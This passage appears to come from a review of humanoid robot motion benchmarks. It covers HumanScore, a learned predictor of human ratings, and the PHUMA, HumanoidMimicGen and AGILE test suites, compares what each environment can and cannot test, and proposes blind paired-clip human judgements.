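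HumanTracker adds a third measure, HumanScore, which predicts how people would judge a simulated movement. On the fast movements, SONIC scored 41.0 out of 100 and TWIST2 scored 16.9. HumanScore is itself a reward learned from preferences, so it has the same weaknesses as the methods it might evaluate. Six doctoral researchers in robotics supplied the labels, following a fixed order of criteria with balance first and naturalness last. They compared movements from the same four systems that the benchmark then scored, so HumanScore's accuracy on a very different system is less certain.

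Other recent projects test policies in different ways. *PHUMA* (2025) holds back about 7,500 motions to test whether a policy can follow movements it never trained on. *HumanoidMimicGen* (2026) has nine tasks that combine walking with handling objects, each scored as a success or a failure. *AGILE* (2026) tests trained humanoids in both repeatable and random scenarios and reports the quality of their motion.

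| Environment | What it can test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard MuJoCo robots | return under a known formula, with many earlier results for comparison | posture, and learning without help from episode endings |
| seals | learning without help from episode endings | human judgement |
| DeepMind Control Suite | target speeds and simple posture goals in fixed-length episodes | how the legs move |
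| LocoMuJoCo | closeness to recorded motion on many bodies | good movement that differs from the recording |
| HumanoidBench | a range of humanoid tasks with known rewards | demonstrations |
| HumanTracker | motion following, including predicted human ratings | goals without a recording to follow |
| PHUMA | following unseen motions | goals without a recording to follow |
| HumanoidMimicGen | whether the robot completes a task | how well it moves while doing so |

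These scores can't establish that a robot follows a person's intention when no formula or recording expresses that intention, so researchers who claim this have to collect new judgements. They could show people pairs of clips from the finished policies, in random order and without the methods' names, and ask which robot better does what the original person asked for. The clips should include a policy trained on a formula written from the same instructions. If people like that policy just as much, the preference labels added nothing beyond the instructions.
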